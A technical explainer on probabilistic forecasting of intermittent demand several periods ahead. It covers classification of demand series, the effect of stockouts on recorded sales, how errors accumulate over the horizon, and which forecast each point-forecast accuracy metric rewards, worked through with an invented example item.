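# Probabilistic forecasting of intermittent demand several periods ahead, and what point-forecast metrics measure

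## What is intermittent demand, and what does a forecast of it consist of?

Intermittent demand is demand that is zero in many periods and positive, usually small, in the others. A hardware shop may sell two hinges of a particular size on a Monday and none for the next three weeks. Anyone who stocks such goods has to decide how many to hold before knowing whether a customer will come. Because replacements take days or months to arrive, they need a forecast that covers several periods. Research on forecasting such items goes back to a 1972 paper by J. D. Croston, and for decades afterwards most methods produced a single number, roughly the average demand per period. Newer methods give a probability for each amount customers might ask for.

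Spare parts are the classic example of intermittent demand. *Forecasting the Intermittent Demand for Slow-Moving Items* (Snyder, Ord and Beaumont, 2010) points out that some slow-moving parts, such as aircraft engines, can be very expensive, but that cheap ones matter too because they often make up a large share of the items in stock. Demand for a part may also drift, rising as the machines that use it age and falling as they fail for good or go out of service. Forecasters often have few recorded demands to work with. In the paper's monthly data from a US car maker, 2,509 parts had complete records over 51 months, but only 1,046 of them had at least ten months with any demand and some demand in both the first and the last 15 months.

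The Royal Air Force parts data (RAF) are sparser still. They record monthly demand for 5,000 spare parts from 1996 to 2002, and 90% of the values are zero, according to *fable.intermittent* (Damato, Zambon and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software package and benchmark for intermittent series. On average, each part has demand in about eight months of the seven years, so a forecaster has only about eight values from which to estimate how large its demands tend to be.

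Retail produces similar series when sales are recorded for each product in each shop. The best-known collection comes from the M5 competition of 2020, in which thousands of teams forecast Walmart's unit sales. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes 30,490 series, one for each of 3,049 products in each of ten US shops. The series cover up to 1,969 days, and teams had to forecast the next 28. Intermittent series were new to the M competitions, although the organisers call them typical of sales at this level of detail.

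One invented item will serve for worked numbers. Its daily demand is independent from day to day, with these probabilities:

| Units demanded in a day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Mean demand is 0.85 units a day and the variance is about 2.13. For real items, the probabilities are unknown and may change.

### Measuring and classifying intermittence

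Two statistics describe how irregular a series is. ADI is the average number of periods from one demand to the next, so an ADI of 1 means demand in every period. The example item has demand on 40% of days, which gives an ADI of 1/0.40 = 2.5 days. CV², the squared coefficient of variation, is the variance of the non-zero demand sizes divided by the square of their mean. On days when the example item sells, it sells 2.125 units on average with a variance of about 2.61, so its CV² is about 0.58.

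Six datasets recur in the research. Except for Pasta, the ADI and CV² figures below are averages across series, taken from *Intermittent time series forecasting* (Damato, Rubattu and colleagues, 2026). The Pasta figures are medians, taken from Damato, Zambon and colleagues.

| Dataset | Contents | Series | Length | Periods to forecast | ADI | CV² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAF | Air force spare parts | 5,000 | 84 months | 12 | 9.8 | 0.6 |
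| M5 | Walmart products by shop | 30,490 | 1,969 days | 28 | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| Auto | Automotive items | 3,000 | 24 months | 6 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Carparts | Parts from a US car maker | 2,493 | 51 months | 6 | 5.6 | 0.3 |
| UCI | Products of an online shop | 1,191 | 90 days | 14 | 10.1 | 1.2 |
| Pasta | Pasta products, with promotions | 118 | 1,798 days | 28 | 1.25 | 0.61 |

Some of these labels are imprecise. Damato, Rubattu and colleagues describe Auto as vehicle sales, while Damato, Zambon and colleagues describe it as demand for spare parts. Carparts comes from the car maker's records that Snyder and colleagues used. The full set has 2,674 series, according to the published version of their paper, *Forecasting the intermittent demand for slow-moving inventories*. Some benchmarks also use only part of M5. TinyM5, the subset in *fable.intermittent*, has 280 series with 51% zeros and a median ADI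 of 2.06, so it may be considerably less sparse than the full data.

The usual classification divides series at an ADI of 1.32 and a CV² of 0.49. Series below both values are smooth, and series above both are lumpy. Erratic series have frequent demands of very uneven size, and intermittent series have rare demands of fairly even size. "Intermittent" is also the general word for series with many zeros, including lumpy ones. The example item has an ADI of 2.5 and a CV² of 0.58, so it is lumpy.

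The two cut-offs began as a rule for choosing between forecasting methods, not as a definition of intermittency. Syntetos, Boylan and Croston (2005), in *On the categorization of demand patterns*, objected that software vendors drew up categories arbitrarily and then looked for a method to suit each. They instead compared methods first and derived the categories from the results. They compared the theoretical mean squared error of Croston's method, which forecasts the size of demands and the gap between them separately, with that of a bias-corrected version by Syntetos and Boylan. The corrected version had the lower error whenever ADI exceeded 1.32 or CV² exceeded 0.49. Below both values, neither method was always more accurate (at a CV² of 0.15, for example, the better method changed at an ADI of 1.20), and they assigned that whole region to Croston's original method because it was the better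 choice in most cases.

The ADI cut-off depends on which two methods are compared. It was 1.20 when Syntetos and colleagues compared the corrected version with ordinary exponential smoothing, a running average that gives recent periods more weight. An earlier simulation by Johnston and Boylan, which compared Croston's method with exponential smoothing, gave 1.25. All of these comparisons concern the squared error of a single-number forecast. The classes are useful for describing a dataset, but their derivation does not show which method gives the best probabilities for a lumpy item. Damato, Rubattu and colleagues therefore include every series with at least one zero instead of treating 1.32 as a definition, and they report that their results stay much the same under the stricter threshold.

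The class also depends on the length of the recording period. If the example item's sales are recorded weekly rather than daily, only 0.60⁷, or about 3%, of periods have no demand. Its ADI falls to 1.03 and its CV² to 0.38, so it is classed as smooth instead of lumpy, even though its customers haven't changed. An ADI of 9.8 in the monthly RAF data means nearly ten months between demands, while an ADI of 6.2 in the daily M5 data means about six days.

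Even so, the classes show how much retailers differ. *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* (Theodorou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) classifies the series of Walmart, Corporación Favorita (a South American grocer whose data come from Ecuador) and a Greek supermarket chain. *Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting* (2025) classifies another retailer's series in the same way.

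| Share of series (%) | Smooth | Erratic | Intermittent | Lumpy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart (M5) | 6.8 | 2.9 | 73.4 | 17.0 |
| Greek chain | 10.6 | 18.1 | 29.6 | 41.8 |
| Corporación Favorita | 23.1 | 20.7 | 25.4 | 30.9 |
| Retailer in *Comparative Analysis* | 2.4 | 3.1 | 70.1 | 23.5 |

Demand sizes vary much more at the Greek chain and at Favorita than at Walmart, probably because those two firms rely on promotions, whereas Walmart keeps its prices constantly low. Theodorou and colleagues compared 42 statistical features of the series and concluded that M5 represents the other two firms fairly well. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, is less convinced that Walmart is a typical retailer, because most retailers do run promotions. The demand sizes in the table support Kolassa's view, and they mean that a method that does well on M5 has been tested relatively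 little on large, erratic spikes.

### From a single number to a distribution

A point forecast is a single number that estimates a future value. For tomorrow's demand for the example item, a forecaster could defend either the mean, 0.85, or the median, which is 0 because demand is zero on more than half of all days. Both are correct summaries of the item's demand, and which one scores better depends on the accuracy measure. Neither shows that demand is six units on one day in twenty.

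A predictive distribution assigns a probability to every possible future value. For the example item, it is the table of five probabilities above. For a real item, the forecaster has to estimate it, and the bell curve is a poor choice. Kolassa notes that the usual method, taking the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation, produces fractional and even negative sales. For the example item, it gives demand a 1% chance of exceeding about 4.2 units and a 1% chance of falling below about −2.5. Damato, Rubattu and colleagues ask for a distribution that covers only non-negative values, has a lump of probability at zero and has a long upper tail.

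The usual way to get a single number from such a distribution is to take a quantile. The quantile at level τ is the smallest value that demand stays at or below with probability at least τ. For the example item it is 0 at every level up to 0.60, then 1 up to 0.80, 2 up to 0.90 and 3 up to 0.95. At higher levels, including 0.99, it is 6, so no level gives 4 or 5. Small whole-number quantiles like these are normal in shops. When Kolassa took 97.5% quantiles for M5 from each series' own sales history, about 80% of them were six units or fewer.

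The horizon, h, is the number of periods ahead that a forecast covers, such as 28 days in M5 or 12 months for the RAF parts. Damato, Rubattu and colleagues define a probabilistic forecast as one joint distribution for all h periods, given the history. Unlike h separate distributions, a joint distribution also describes how demand in different periods is related, for example whether a busy day tends to follow another. Many methods supply it as a large number of sample paths, each a simulated sequence of demands up to the horizon.

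A business that holds stock mostly cares about lead-time demand, the total demand between placing a replenishment order and receiving it, because the goods on hand have to cover that total. If the supplier of the example item takes five days, mean lead-time demand is 5 × 0.85 = 4.25 units. The rest of the distribution is harder to forecast than the mean. Snyder and colleagues observed that empirical work had concentrated heavily on point forecasts, although the main purpose of forecasting these items was to plan stock.

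Stock planning calls for an upper quantile because shortages and leftovers rarely cost the same. In the simplest case, a shop fills its shelf to q units each morning and carries nothing over to the next day. Each unit left in the evening costs c, and each unit of unmet demand costs b. Stocking one more unit wastes c if demand is q or less, and saves b if demand is higher. The extra unit is worth stocking as long as the probability of demand at or below q is smaller than b/(b + c), so the cheapest stock is the quantile at that level. If a shortage costs 99 times as much as a leftover, the level is 0.99, and the shop should hold 6 units of the example item. Its expected cost is then 5.15c a day, against 45.15c if it rounds the mean and holds one unit. If the two costs are equal, the level is 0.50 and the cheapest stock is zero.

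### Demand and recorded sales

These forecasts are of demand, the amount customers wanted, but most shops record sales, the amount customers got. *Learning When to Restart* (2025), which studies the same one-period stock problem, defines recorded sales as the smaller of stock and demand. If a shop sells four units and has stock left, demand was four, but if the shelf is empty afterwards, the shop knows only that demand was at least four (*The Data Debt of Stockouts*, 2026).

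The loss is in the upper tail, which the stock decision depends on. Suppose the shop stocks two units of the example item every morning. It will record sales of 0, 1 and 2 on 60%, 20% and 20% of days. The mean of the record is 0.60 instead of 0.85, and its 99% quantile is 2 instead of 6. A manager who sets stock from that record will keep ordering two units, and the new records will seem to confirm the choice. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) points out that such records are not a representative sample of demand, because past stock levels have cut off the high values. According to *Predicting Demand from Sales Data in the Presence of Stockouts*, how far a forecast goes wrong depends on how often stockouts happen, how variable demand is and how strongly one period's demand resembles the last.

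Zeros are ambiguous for the same reason. A zero in a sales file can mean that no customer came, that the shelf was empty, or that the shop did not yet carry the product. Makridakis and colleagues accounted for products introduced later in M5 by starting the period used to scale each series' errors at its first sale. Stockouts are harder to remove because the M5 files give prices, calendar events and the days on which shops accepted food-assistance benefits, but no stock levels. M5 scores therefore measure how well a method forecasts Walmart's sales, and a method that correctly predicted demand on a day when the shelf ran empty would receive a worse score for it.

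## Why do zeros and low counts make forecasts several periods ahead hard?

Even if a shop never runs out of stock, so that its sales equal demand, only the few periods with a sale show how much customers buy. If a forecaster has eight recorded demands for the example item, as many as an average RAF part has, their average will typically be off by about 0.57 units, or 27% of the item's true mean demand size of 2.125 units. The upper tail is even harder to estimate. One demand in eight is for six units, so there is a 34% chance that none of the eight recorded demands is that large. A forecaster who relied on such a record would put the 99% quantile of demand size at 3 or less instead of 6.

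Homburg, Weiß and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Approximate Point Forecasting of Count Processes*, likewise found that estimation error barely affected forecasts of the median but severely affected those of the 95% quantile. They simulated 1,000 count series for each setting, fitted a model of the correct form to each, and compared its forecasts with those of the true process. For their basic model, the fitted version's forecasts were exactly right at least 60% of the time for the median and at least 40% for the 95% quantile.

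Some estimation methods also make systematic errors on sparse data. In *Robust compound Poisson parameter estimation for inventory control*, Prak, Teunter and colleagues (2021) simulated customers who arrive at random and each order a random amount. With one customer every 16 periods on average, 94% of periods had no demand. After 200 periods, the standard method, which uses the mean and variance of demand per period, still overestimated the arrival rate by 13% and underestimated the average order by 8%, on average. A method that starts from the share of periods with no demand had a bias below 1% after only 50 periods. A better method can remove most of the bias, but its estimates still vary by chance because 200 such periods include only about 12 with any demand.

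### Weak patterns and shifting levels

The day of the week is one of the few things that could make forecasts differ between days over the next two weeks, but its effect is hard to detect in sparse data. Suppose the example item sold 50% more on Saturdays, or about 0.43 units more than on other days. After ten weeks, the measured difference would have a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 0.50 units, which is larger than the effect. After a year, it would still be about 0.22 units. Fitting a separate level for each weekday would therefore include a lot of noise in the forecast, but a forecaster who ignored weekdays would miss a real pattern. Berry, Helman and West (2018), in *Probabilistic forecasting of heterogeneous consumer transaction-sales time series*, address this by sharing information about weekly patterns among related supermarket items.

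Even a model of the correct type can give the wrong quantile. When Homburg and colleagues fitted one to 75 observations, its 95% quantile was exactly right 69% of the time for series with no trend or seasonal pattern, and 60% of the time for series with the strongest trend and seasonal pattern they tried.

The level of demand can also change, and sparse data make changes hard to recognise. If a spare part has a 10% chance of demand each month, independently of other months, it has a 28% chance of going a whole year without any. A year of zeros may therefore mean that the part is obsolete, or it may be due to chance. For about 60% of the 1,046 car-parts series that Snyder and colleagues studied, a model with a constant mean scored best on a standard model-selection criterion, although models with a changing mean forecast better on average. Demand for most of those parts may have been stable,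 or 45 months of sparse data may have been too few to reveal a change.

The usual precaution is to give old observations less weight, but this also discards evidence. Bai and Chu (2025) calculate how much in *When Does Pooling Pay?* If a forecaster multiplies the weight of every past observation by w each period, the weights never add up to more than 1/(1 − w). With w = 0.95, even decades of data carry no more weight than 20 fresh observations, and the standard error of the example item's estimated mean is always at least 0.23 units, more than a quarter of the mean.

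Bai and Chu's experiments also show that a short history contains little information. Their method combines each item's history with information from other items. On the Auto and RAF data, removing the information from other items made forecasts about 1% worse when the full history was available. With only six periods of history, it made them 5% worse on one dataset and 12% worse on the other.

### Why the bell curve fits badly

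Forecasts of low counts can be less accurate when they assume a standard shape such as the bell curve, which is convenient when data are scarce because only a mean and a standard deviation need estimating. Homburg and colleagues tested this on simulated counts, rounding the bell curve's forecasts up to whole numbers. For series that averaged one to five units and had a correlation of 0.8 between successive periods, the bell curve's median forecasts had a mean absolute error 1.5 to 3 times that of the true model.

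The bell curve's errors in the upper tail went in both directions. In the basic model, its 95% quantile was usually too high, but its 99% and 99.5% quantiles were more often too low. Extra zeros or extra variability could make the 95% quantile too low as well, so no fixed safety margin would correct all of these errors. Trend and seasonality reduced accuracy further. In the 75-observation test, they lowered the bell curve's share of exact 95% quantiles from 68% to 37%.

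Homburg and colleagues strongly discourage the approximation for series that average ten units or fewer, although they find it reasonable for forecasting medians when the mean is somewhat below ten and successive counts are only weakly related. The median forecasts improved at longer horizons, but the error in the 95% quantile was about the same six periods ahead as one period ahead.

Totals over several periods come closer to a bell curve, because sums of many independent amounts tend towards that shape, but this happens slowly for low counts. Under a bell-curve approximation, the 99% quantile of the example item's total demand over five days is 11.8 units, or 12 after rounding up, while the true figure is 14. A shop that held 12 units would run short about 2.1% of the time instead of the intended 1%.

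### Errors in the estimated mean add up

Over a long horizon, busy and quiet days partly cancel out, but an error in the estimated mean accumulates because it shifts every day's forecast in the same direction. If the estimated mean is 0.2 units per day too low, the forecast total is one unit too low after five days and 5.6 units too low after 28.

Prak, Teunter and Syntetos (2017), in *On the Calculation of Safety Stocks when Demand is Forecasted*, give the formula for independent demand with a constant mean. If demand has variance σ² in each period and the estimated mean has variance V, the error in a forecast of the total over L periods has variance

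Lσ² + L²V.

The first term comes from the randomness of demand and the second from error in the estimated mean. The second term grows with the square of L, so it becomes larger relative to the first as the horizon lengthens. The table applies the formula to the example item, with the mean estimated from the last 28 days. All figures are standard deviations in units of demand.

| Days in total | From random demand | From the estimated mean | Both together | Both, if daily errors were independent |
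|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.28 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| 5 | 3.26 | 1.38 | 3.54 | 3.32 |
| 28 | 7.72 | 7.72 | 10.91 | 7.86 |

The error in the estimated mean hardly matters for tomorrow's demand, but over the next 28 days it matters as much as the randomness of demand itself. The last column follows a textbook method that Prak and colleagues criticise, which multiplies the variance of one-period forecast errors by L. This method includes the estimation error but treats it as independent in each period, when all the periods share the same error.

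To see the effect on stock, Prak and colleagues simulated normally distributed demand with a four-period lead time. They estimated the mean from eight past periods and aimed to avoid shortages in 95% of replenishment cycles. They avoided shortages in 89% of cycles when they ignored the estimation error, and in 92% with the textbook method. Because the simulated demand was normally distributed, these figures don't include the difficulties that zeros and long tails add.

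*A general method for addressing forecasting uncertainty in inventory models* (Prak and Teunter, 2019) extends the correction to any demand distribution by modelling the errors in the estimates and building them into the distribution of lead-time demand. With ten observations and no trend, this typically saved between 10% and 30% compared with treating the estimates as exact. Savings were larger for longer lead times, and with a trend they reached 50% to 80% in several scenarios.

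### A flat mean and a changing total

Forecasts of intermittent demand are often a horizontal line. This is correct for the example item, whose demand is independent from day to day, so mean demand is 0.85 units tomorrow and on every later day. Some methods also repeat the entire distribution. For example, Bai and Chu's model gives the same probabilities for every future period until new data arrive.

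The distribution of total demand still changes with the number of days. The chance of no demand is 60% over one day, 36% over two and 8% over five. The standard deviation of the total is 1.7 times its mean over one day and 0.8 times its mean over five.

The two-day total can be worked out by hand. It equals 1, for instance, if one unit sells on either day and none on the other, which has probability 2 × 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.24. Doing the same for every combination gives:

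| Two-day total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (%) | 36 | 24 | 16 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 6.25 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Probability of this total or less (%) | 36 | 60 | 76 | 86 | 89 | 90 | 96.25 | 98.25 | 99.25 | 99.75 | 100 |

The quantiles of the total differ from what a planner would get by adding the quantiles of the two days:

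| Level | Quantile for one day | Two daily quantiles added | Quantile of the two-day total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 95% | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 99% | 6 | 12 | 8 |

Quantiles of single periods cannot simply be added to get the quantile of a total, although means can. Each day's median is 0, but the two-day total is 0 only if nothing sells on either day, which happens 36% of the time, so the median of the total is above 0. Adding the daily 99% quantiles gives 12, but a total of 12 requires two six-unit days in a row, which happens once in 400 pairs of days. Adding therefore gives too much at the 99% level. It gives too little at the 90% level and the right answer at the 95% level only by coincidence. The gap widens with the horizon. Over the five-day lead time, adding the daily 99% quantiles gives 30 units, while the true 99% quantile is 14.

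All of this assumes that demand is independent from day to day. If the second day's demand always equalled the first day's, each day would have the same distribution as before, but the 99% quantile of the total would be 12. To decide whether to hold 8 units or 12, a planner needs to know how demand on the two days is related as well as each day's distribution.

### Three ways to forecast h periods ahead

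A few models have closed formulas for the distribution of demand several periods ahead. If customers arrive at random at a rate of λ per period and each orders an independent random amount, total demand over L periods follows the same kind of distribution as demand in one period, with a rate of λL. The 2021 paper by Prak and colleagues uses this to calculate lead-time demand directly. Other formulas, such as the one Homburg and colleagues have for their basic model, give only the distribution for a single future period. For models without a formula, Homburg and colleagues build a matrix of the probabilities of moving from each count to every other count in one period, then raise it to the power h to get the distribution h periods ahead.

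Formulas are rarely available when the level of demand changes in response to recent sales, so forecasters usually use autoregressive sampling. To generate one sample path, the computer draws a value for the next period, treats it as observed, updates the model, and repeats these steps until it reaches period h.

Snyder and colleagues give an example for a part with a forecast mean of 0.75 units a month. After each month, the new mean is 90% of the old mean plus 10% of that month's demand. The first simulated demand is 0, which lowers the mean to 0.675. The second is 2, which raises it to 0.8075, and the third is 1, so this path totals 3 units. For their forecasts, they simulate 100,000 such paths and use the share with each total to estimate its probability. Berry and colleagues simulate supermarket sales two weeks ahead in a similar way.

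In this example, the mean over all paths is 0.75 every month, so the point forecast is flat. But a high draw raises the mean for the rest of its path, so high months tend to occur together, which raises the variance of the three-month total to 2.74. Combining the three monthly distributions as though they were independent would give a variance of 2.27, which is 17% too low.

Sample paths can also account for the error in the estimated mean if the simulation draws one plausible mean for each path and starts from it. Drawing a new mean every period would let the errors cancel across periods, repeating the textbook mistake of treating them as independent.

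The method has two practical weaknesses. The first is computing time, which limits the number of paths. Damato, Rubattu and colleagues drew 10,000 paths from small models but only 200 from large neural networks. For the example item, 200 paths would give the correct 99% quantile of the two-day total only about half the time, while 10,000 almost always would. The second is that paths get stuck at zero over long horizons in models like the one in the spare-part example, where nothing pulls the mean back to a normal level. A run of simulated zeros lowers the mean, which makes more zeros likely. Snyder and colleagues avoid this in some of their models by adding a pull towards a long-run average. TWEES, a model that Damato, Zambon and colleagues introduced in 2026, has a similar term.

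The remaining approach, direct multi-horizon output, skips the simulation. One model produces the distributions for all h periods at once, or takes the number of periods ahead as an input. Some neural networks work this way, while others use autoregressive sampling. Direct output is fast, but it usually consists of h separate distributions with no information about how the periods are related, so drawing 10,000 values from each does not create genuine sample paths.

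Treating the distributions for each period as independent makes the total look too predictable if periods of high demand tend to occur together. It makes the total look too uncertain if a large order makes another less likely for a while, as when a builder buys enough hinges for a month. Damato, Rubattu and colleagues score each period separately, so their results do not measure how much accuracy the totals lose.

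A planner who needs only the total can forecast it directly by treating the whole lead time as one long period. *Approximations for the Lead Time Variance* examines a similar method that measures past errors in the lead-time total instead of building them up from single-period errors. Using totals avoids the question of how periods are related, but it leaves fewer observations: 51 months of data contain only 17 separate three-month totals. Prak and colleagues (2017) add that items with different lead times would need different period lengths, and that the approach cannot handle lead times that vary at random.

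## Which single number does each point-forecast metric reward?

Even for someone who knew the example item's exact distribution, the best single number to report for tomorrow's demand would depend on how errors are penalized. Berry and West (2018), in *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series*, treat a point forecast as a decision. The forecaster has a predictive distribution and a loss function, which gives the penalty for forecasting f when demand is y, and reports the f with the lowest expected loss. A point-forecast metric is an average of such losses, so the choice of metric determines which summary of the distribution a forecaster should report.

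Organisations choose differently. In a 2007 survey cited by Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, 44% of respondents used absolute percentage error, 36% absolute error and 9% squared error. Academic papers mostly used squared error. For the example item, these three metrics favour three different forecasts:

| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error | Mean percentage error on days with demand |
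|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 2.85 | 100% |
| 0.85 | 1.02 | 2.13 | 42% |
| 1 | 1.05 | 2.15 | 31% |

The best forecast is 0 for absolute error, 0.85 for squared error and 1 for percentage error. All three forecasts come from the same correct distribution, so the differences don't reflect how well the forecaster understands the item.

### Why the winners differ

Expected squared error is the variance of demand plus the squared distance between the forecast and the mean. The forecaster can't change the variance, which is 2.13 here, so the best forecast is the mean, which makes the distance zero. A forecast of 1 is 0.15 away from the mean and adds 0.15², or about 0.02, to the expected squared error.

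The median of demand is the forecast that minimizes expected absolute error. Raising the forecast by a small step increases the error by that step if demand is at or below the current forecast, and reduces it by the same amount if demand is above it. Raising the forecast therefore helps only while demand is more likely than not to exceed it. The example item has no demand on 60% of days, so its median is 0. Raising its forecast from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the error on those days and subtracts 1 on the other 40%, so the expected error rises from 0.85 to 1.05.

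Quantile loss weights each unit of under-forecast by τ and each unit of over-forecast by 1 − τ. This is the shelf-stocking problem again, with τ as the cost of a shortage and 1 − τ as the cost of a leftover, so the best forecast is the quantile at level τ. Computing the loss at many levels can also score a whole distribution.

Percentage error divides each error by the demand that occurred. An error of one unit counts six times as much on a one-unit day as on a six-unit day. The argument about small steps still works, but each outcome now has weight p(y)/y instead of p(y). The best forecast is the median of the distribution proportional to p(y)/y, which Gneiting calls the (−1)-median. For the example item's days with demand, the weights are:

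| Units demanded | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of days with demand | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| p(y)/y | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| Share of total weight | 73% | 18% | 6% | 3% |

One-unit days have 73% of the weight, so the best forecast for percentage error is 1, although demand averages 2.125 on days with any demand. Forecasting that average would give a mean percentage error of 70%, more than twice the 31% for a forecast of 1. The commentary *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives the example of a smooth, right-skewed distribution with a mean of 2. The best forecast for that distribution is 2 for squared error, 1.68 for absolute error and 0.69 for percentage error.

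A simulation by Gneiting shows how badly this can mislead an evaluator. It compares forecasts of a volatile asset price over 100,000 days. One forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and reported the true mean each day, while another reported 0.05 every day. The constant forecast had a slightly lower mean absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) and a percentage error about one-eighteenth as large, but a higher squared error (7.61 against 5.07). When the informed forecaster reported the best number for absolute error instead of the mean, that error fell to 0.86. Knowing the process therefore helped under absolute error too, but only when the forecaster reported the number that the metric rewards.

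### The reward for forecasting zero

If an item has no demand in more than half of all periods, its median demand is zero, so a forecast of zero minimizes expected absolute error. Kolassa (2016), in *Assessing predictive count data distributions*, gives three examples of Poisson-distributed demand, with means of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 units per period. Zero is the best forecast for absolute error in all three, although mean demand in the third is twelve times that in the first.

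Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2013), in *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting*, tested the effect by simulating 100,000 periods of demand for each of four patterns. They compared exponential smoothing, the bias-corrected version of Croston's method, and a forecast of zero in every period. These are their results for the pattern with demand in 20% of periods and very uneven demand sizes:

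| | Always zero | Croston, corrected | Exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.26 |
| Mean squared error | 7.36 | 6.83 | 7.10 |

Always forecasting zero had the lowest mean absolute error in three of the four patterns. In the fourth, half of all periods had demand, almost always for one unit, and the three methods' errors were within 0.0002 of each other. This agrees with the theory, because when half of all periods have no demand, every forecast between 0 and 1 has the same expected absolute error.

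Absolute error can also hide real differences between models. Berry and West compared two models on a spaghetti product with no sales on 91% of days. Both models forecast a median of zero throughout, so their absolute errors were identical at every horizon from one to 14 days. One model was about 4% better on squared error, on average, and about 3% better on a score for the whole distribution.

Squared error is a safer choice, but a zero forecast can still score better on it if the estimated mean is poor enough. Prestwich and colleagues cite a study of air force parts by Teunter and Duncan in which always forecasting zero beat exponential smoothing on both absolute and root mean squared error. A short calculation suggests how this can happen. A zero forecast misses the mean by the full size of the mean, so it wins on squared error when the estimate is typically off by more than that amount.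 For demand that is independent over time, with the average ADI and CV² of the RAF parts, this happens once exponential smoothing gives the latest month a weight of more than about 0.13, and forecasters often use weights of that size. A zero forecast that wins on squared error is therefore a sign that the competing estimates are too noisy, and giving recent months less weight may be enough to beat it.

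### Repairing percentage error

The mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE, is the average of |y − f|/y, expressed as a percentage. This means dividing by zero whenever demand is zero, which happens on 60% of days for the example item. According to Prestwich and colleagues, many commercial packages still report a MAPE by leaving those periods out, so the forecasts for them don't affect the score. Suppose an item sells one unit on 10% of days and nothing otherwise. A forecast of one unit every day would have a MAPE of 0% when calculated this way, although it predicts ten times the actual sales.

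The symmetric version, sMAPE, divides by the average of demand and forecast instead of by demand. This avoids division by zero unless both are zero, in which case an evaluator can count the error as zero. But on a day without demand, any positive forecast, whether 0.01 or 100, has an error of 200%. sMAPE therefore rewards forecasting zero even more strongly than absolute error does. For the example item, always forecasting zero has an expected sMAPE of 80%, compared with 144% for a forecast of 0.85 and 139% for a forecast of 1. Raising the forecast from 0 to just 0.01 increases the expected error from 80% to 199%.

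sMAPE also isn't symmetric in the way most people would expect. If demand is 2 units, a forecast of 1 has an error of 67% and a forecast of 3 has an error of 40%. In *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) describe a modified version whose denominator can't fall below a fixed minimum. They point out that no single minimum suits both a series that never exceeds 1 and one that reaches 1,000, and that the modified metric doesn't reward any recognised summary such as the mean or median.

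Berry and West describe another extension, ZAPE, which uses the ordinary percentage error on days with demand and a separate penalty l(f), which increases with the forecast, on days without. This makes the metric usable for intermittent demand, but someone has to choose the penalty, and that choice can determine which forecast scores best. If the penalty is k times the forecast, the best forecast for the example item is 1 if k is below about 0.46 and 0 if k is higher. A business could set k if it knew what an unnecessary unit costs relative to a percentage error, but few businesses are likely to know this.

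A simpler approach is to divide the total absolute error over the horizon by total demand. This weighted percentage error, or wMAPE, is defined as long as the item sells at least once. In the long run it is 100% for a forecast of 0, 120% for 0.85 and 124% for 1. For a given series and test period, every method's total error is divided by the same total demand, so wMAPE ranks methods in the same order as absolute error, and a forecast of 0 still scores best. If the horizon is a single period, wMAPE is the ordinary percentage error.

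### Scaling errors by the item's own history

Unscaled errors are hard to compare across items, because an error of ten units is small for a product that sells 1,000 and large for one that sells one. One solution is to divide each error by the error of a simple benchmark in the same period, usually a forecast that repeats the last value. This often fails on intermittent data. For the example item, demand is the same on two successive days 41.5% of the time, so the benchmark's error would be zero on those days and the ratio would be undefined.

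Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed dividing by the benchmark's average error over the historical data instead. Their mean absolute scaled error, MASE, is the mean absolute error divided by the mean absolute change from one past period to the next. RMSSE does the same with squared errors and then takes the square root, and the M5 competition used it for accuracy. With a long history, the example item's mean absolute change is 1.265 units and its mean squared change is 4.255, which gives:

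| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.672 | 0.818 |
| 0.85 | 0.806 | 0.707 |
| 1 | 0.830 | 0.711 |

MASE and RMSSE scale errors by a divisor that is fixed before the forecast period starts. Gneiting notes that multiplying a loss by a positive constant leaves the best forecast unchanged, so MASE still rewards the median and RMSSE the mean. MAPE is different because its divisor is the outcome itself. A MASE below 1 can give a false impression of skill. The zero forecast has the best MASE in the table, a third lower than that of the last-value benchmark, but it contains no information about the item.

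Averaging RMSSE over many series changes which forecast it rewards. With a one-period horizon, the square root of a squared error is the absolute error, so the average rewards the median. With a 28-day horizon, the shift is small, and the best constant forecast for a large set of items like the example is a little under 0.8 instead of 0.85. This forecast is slightly too low because the square root reduces the influence of test periods with very large errors, which tend to be those with high demand.

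Scaling also gives some sparse series a very large influence on an average, which can exceed that of a part with regular customers. A part that sold one unit in 84 months has a mean absolute change of only 2/83, or 0.024. If it sells one more unit in the following 12 months, the zero forecast has a MASE of 3.5, about five times the corresponding figure for the example item. If all past values are the same, the divisor is zero and the metric is undefined. This is a practical problem for new items, since a slow-moving part may well have no demand in its first year.

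The usual MASE divisor is the benchmark's error one period ahead, even when the forecast is for 12 or 28 periods ahead. This mismatch makes no difference for the example item, because yesterday's demand is no better a guide to tomorrow's demand than to next month's. But if demand drifts, forecasts become less accurate further ahead while the divisor stays the same. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that MASE can then be far above 1 and that its values aren't comparable across horizons. Dividing by the benchmark's past errors over the same horizon as the forecast fixes this, but makes the metric more complicated to calculate and explain.

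### Comparing forecasts with a mean rate

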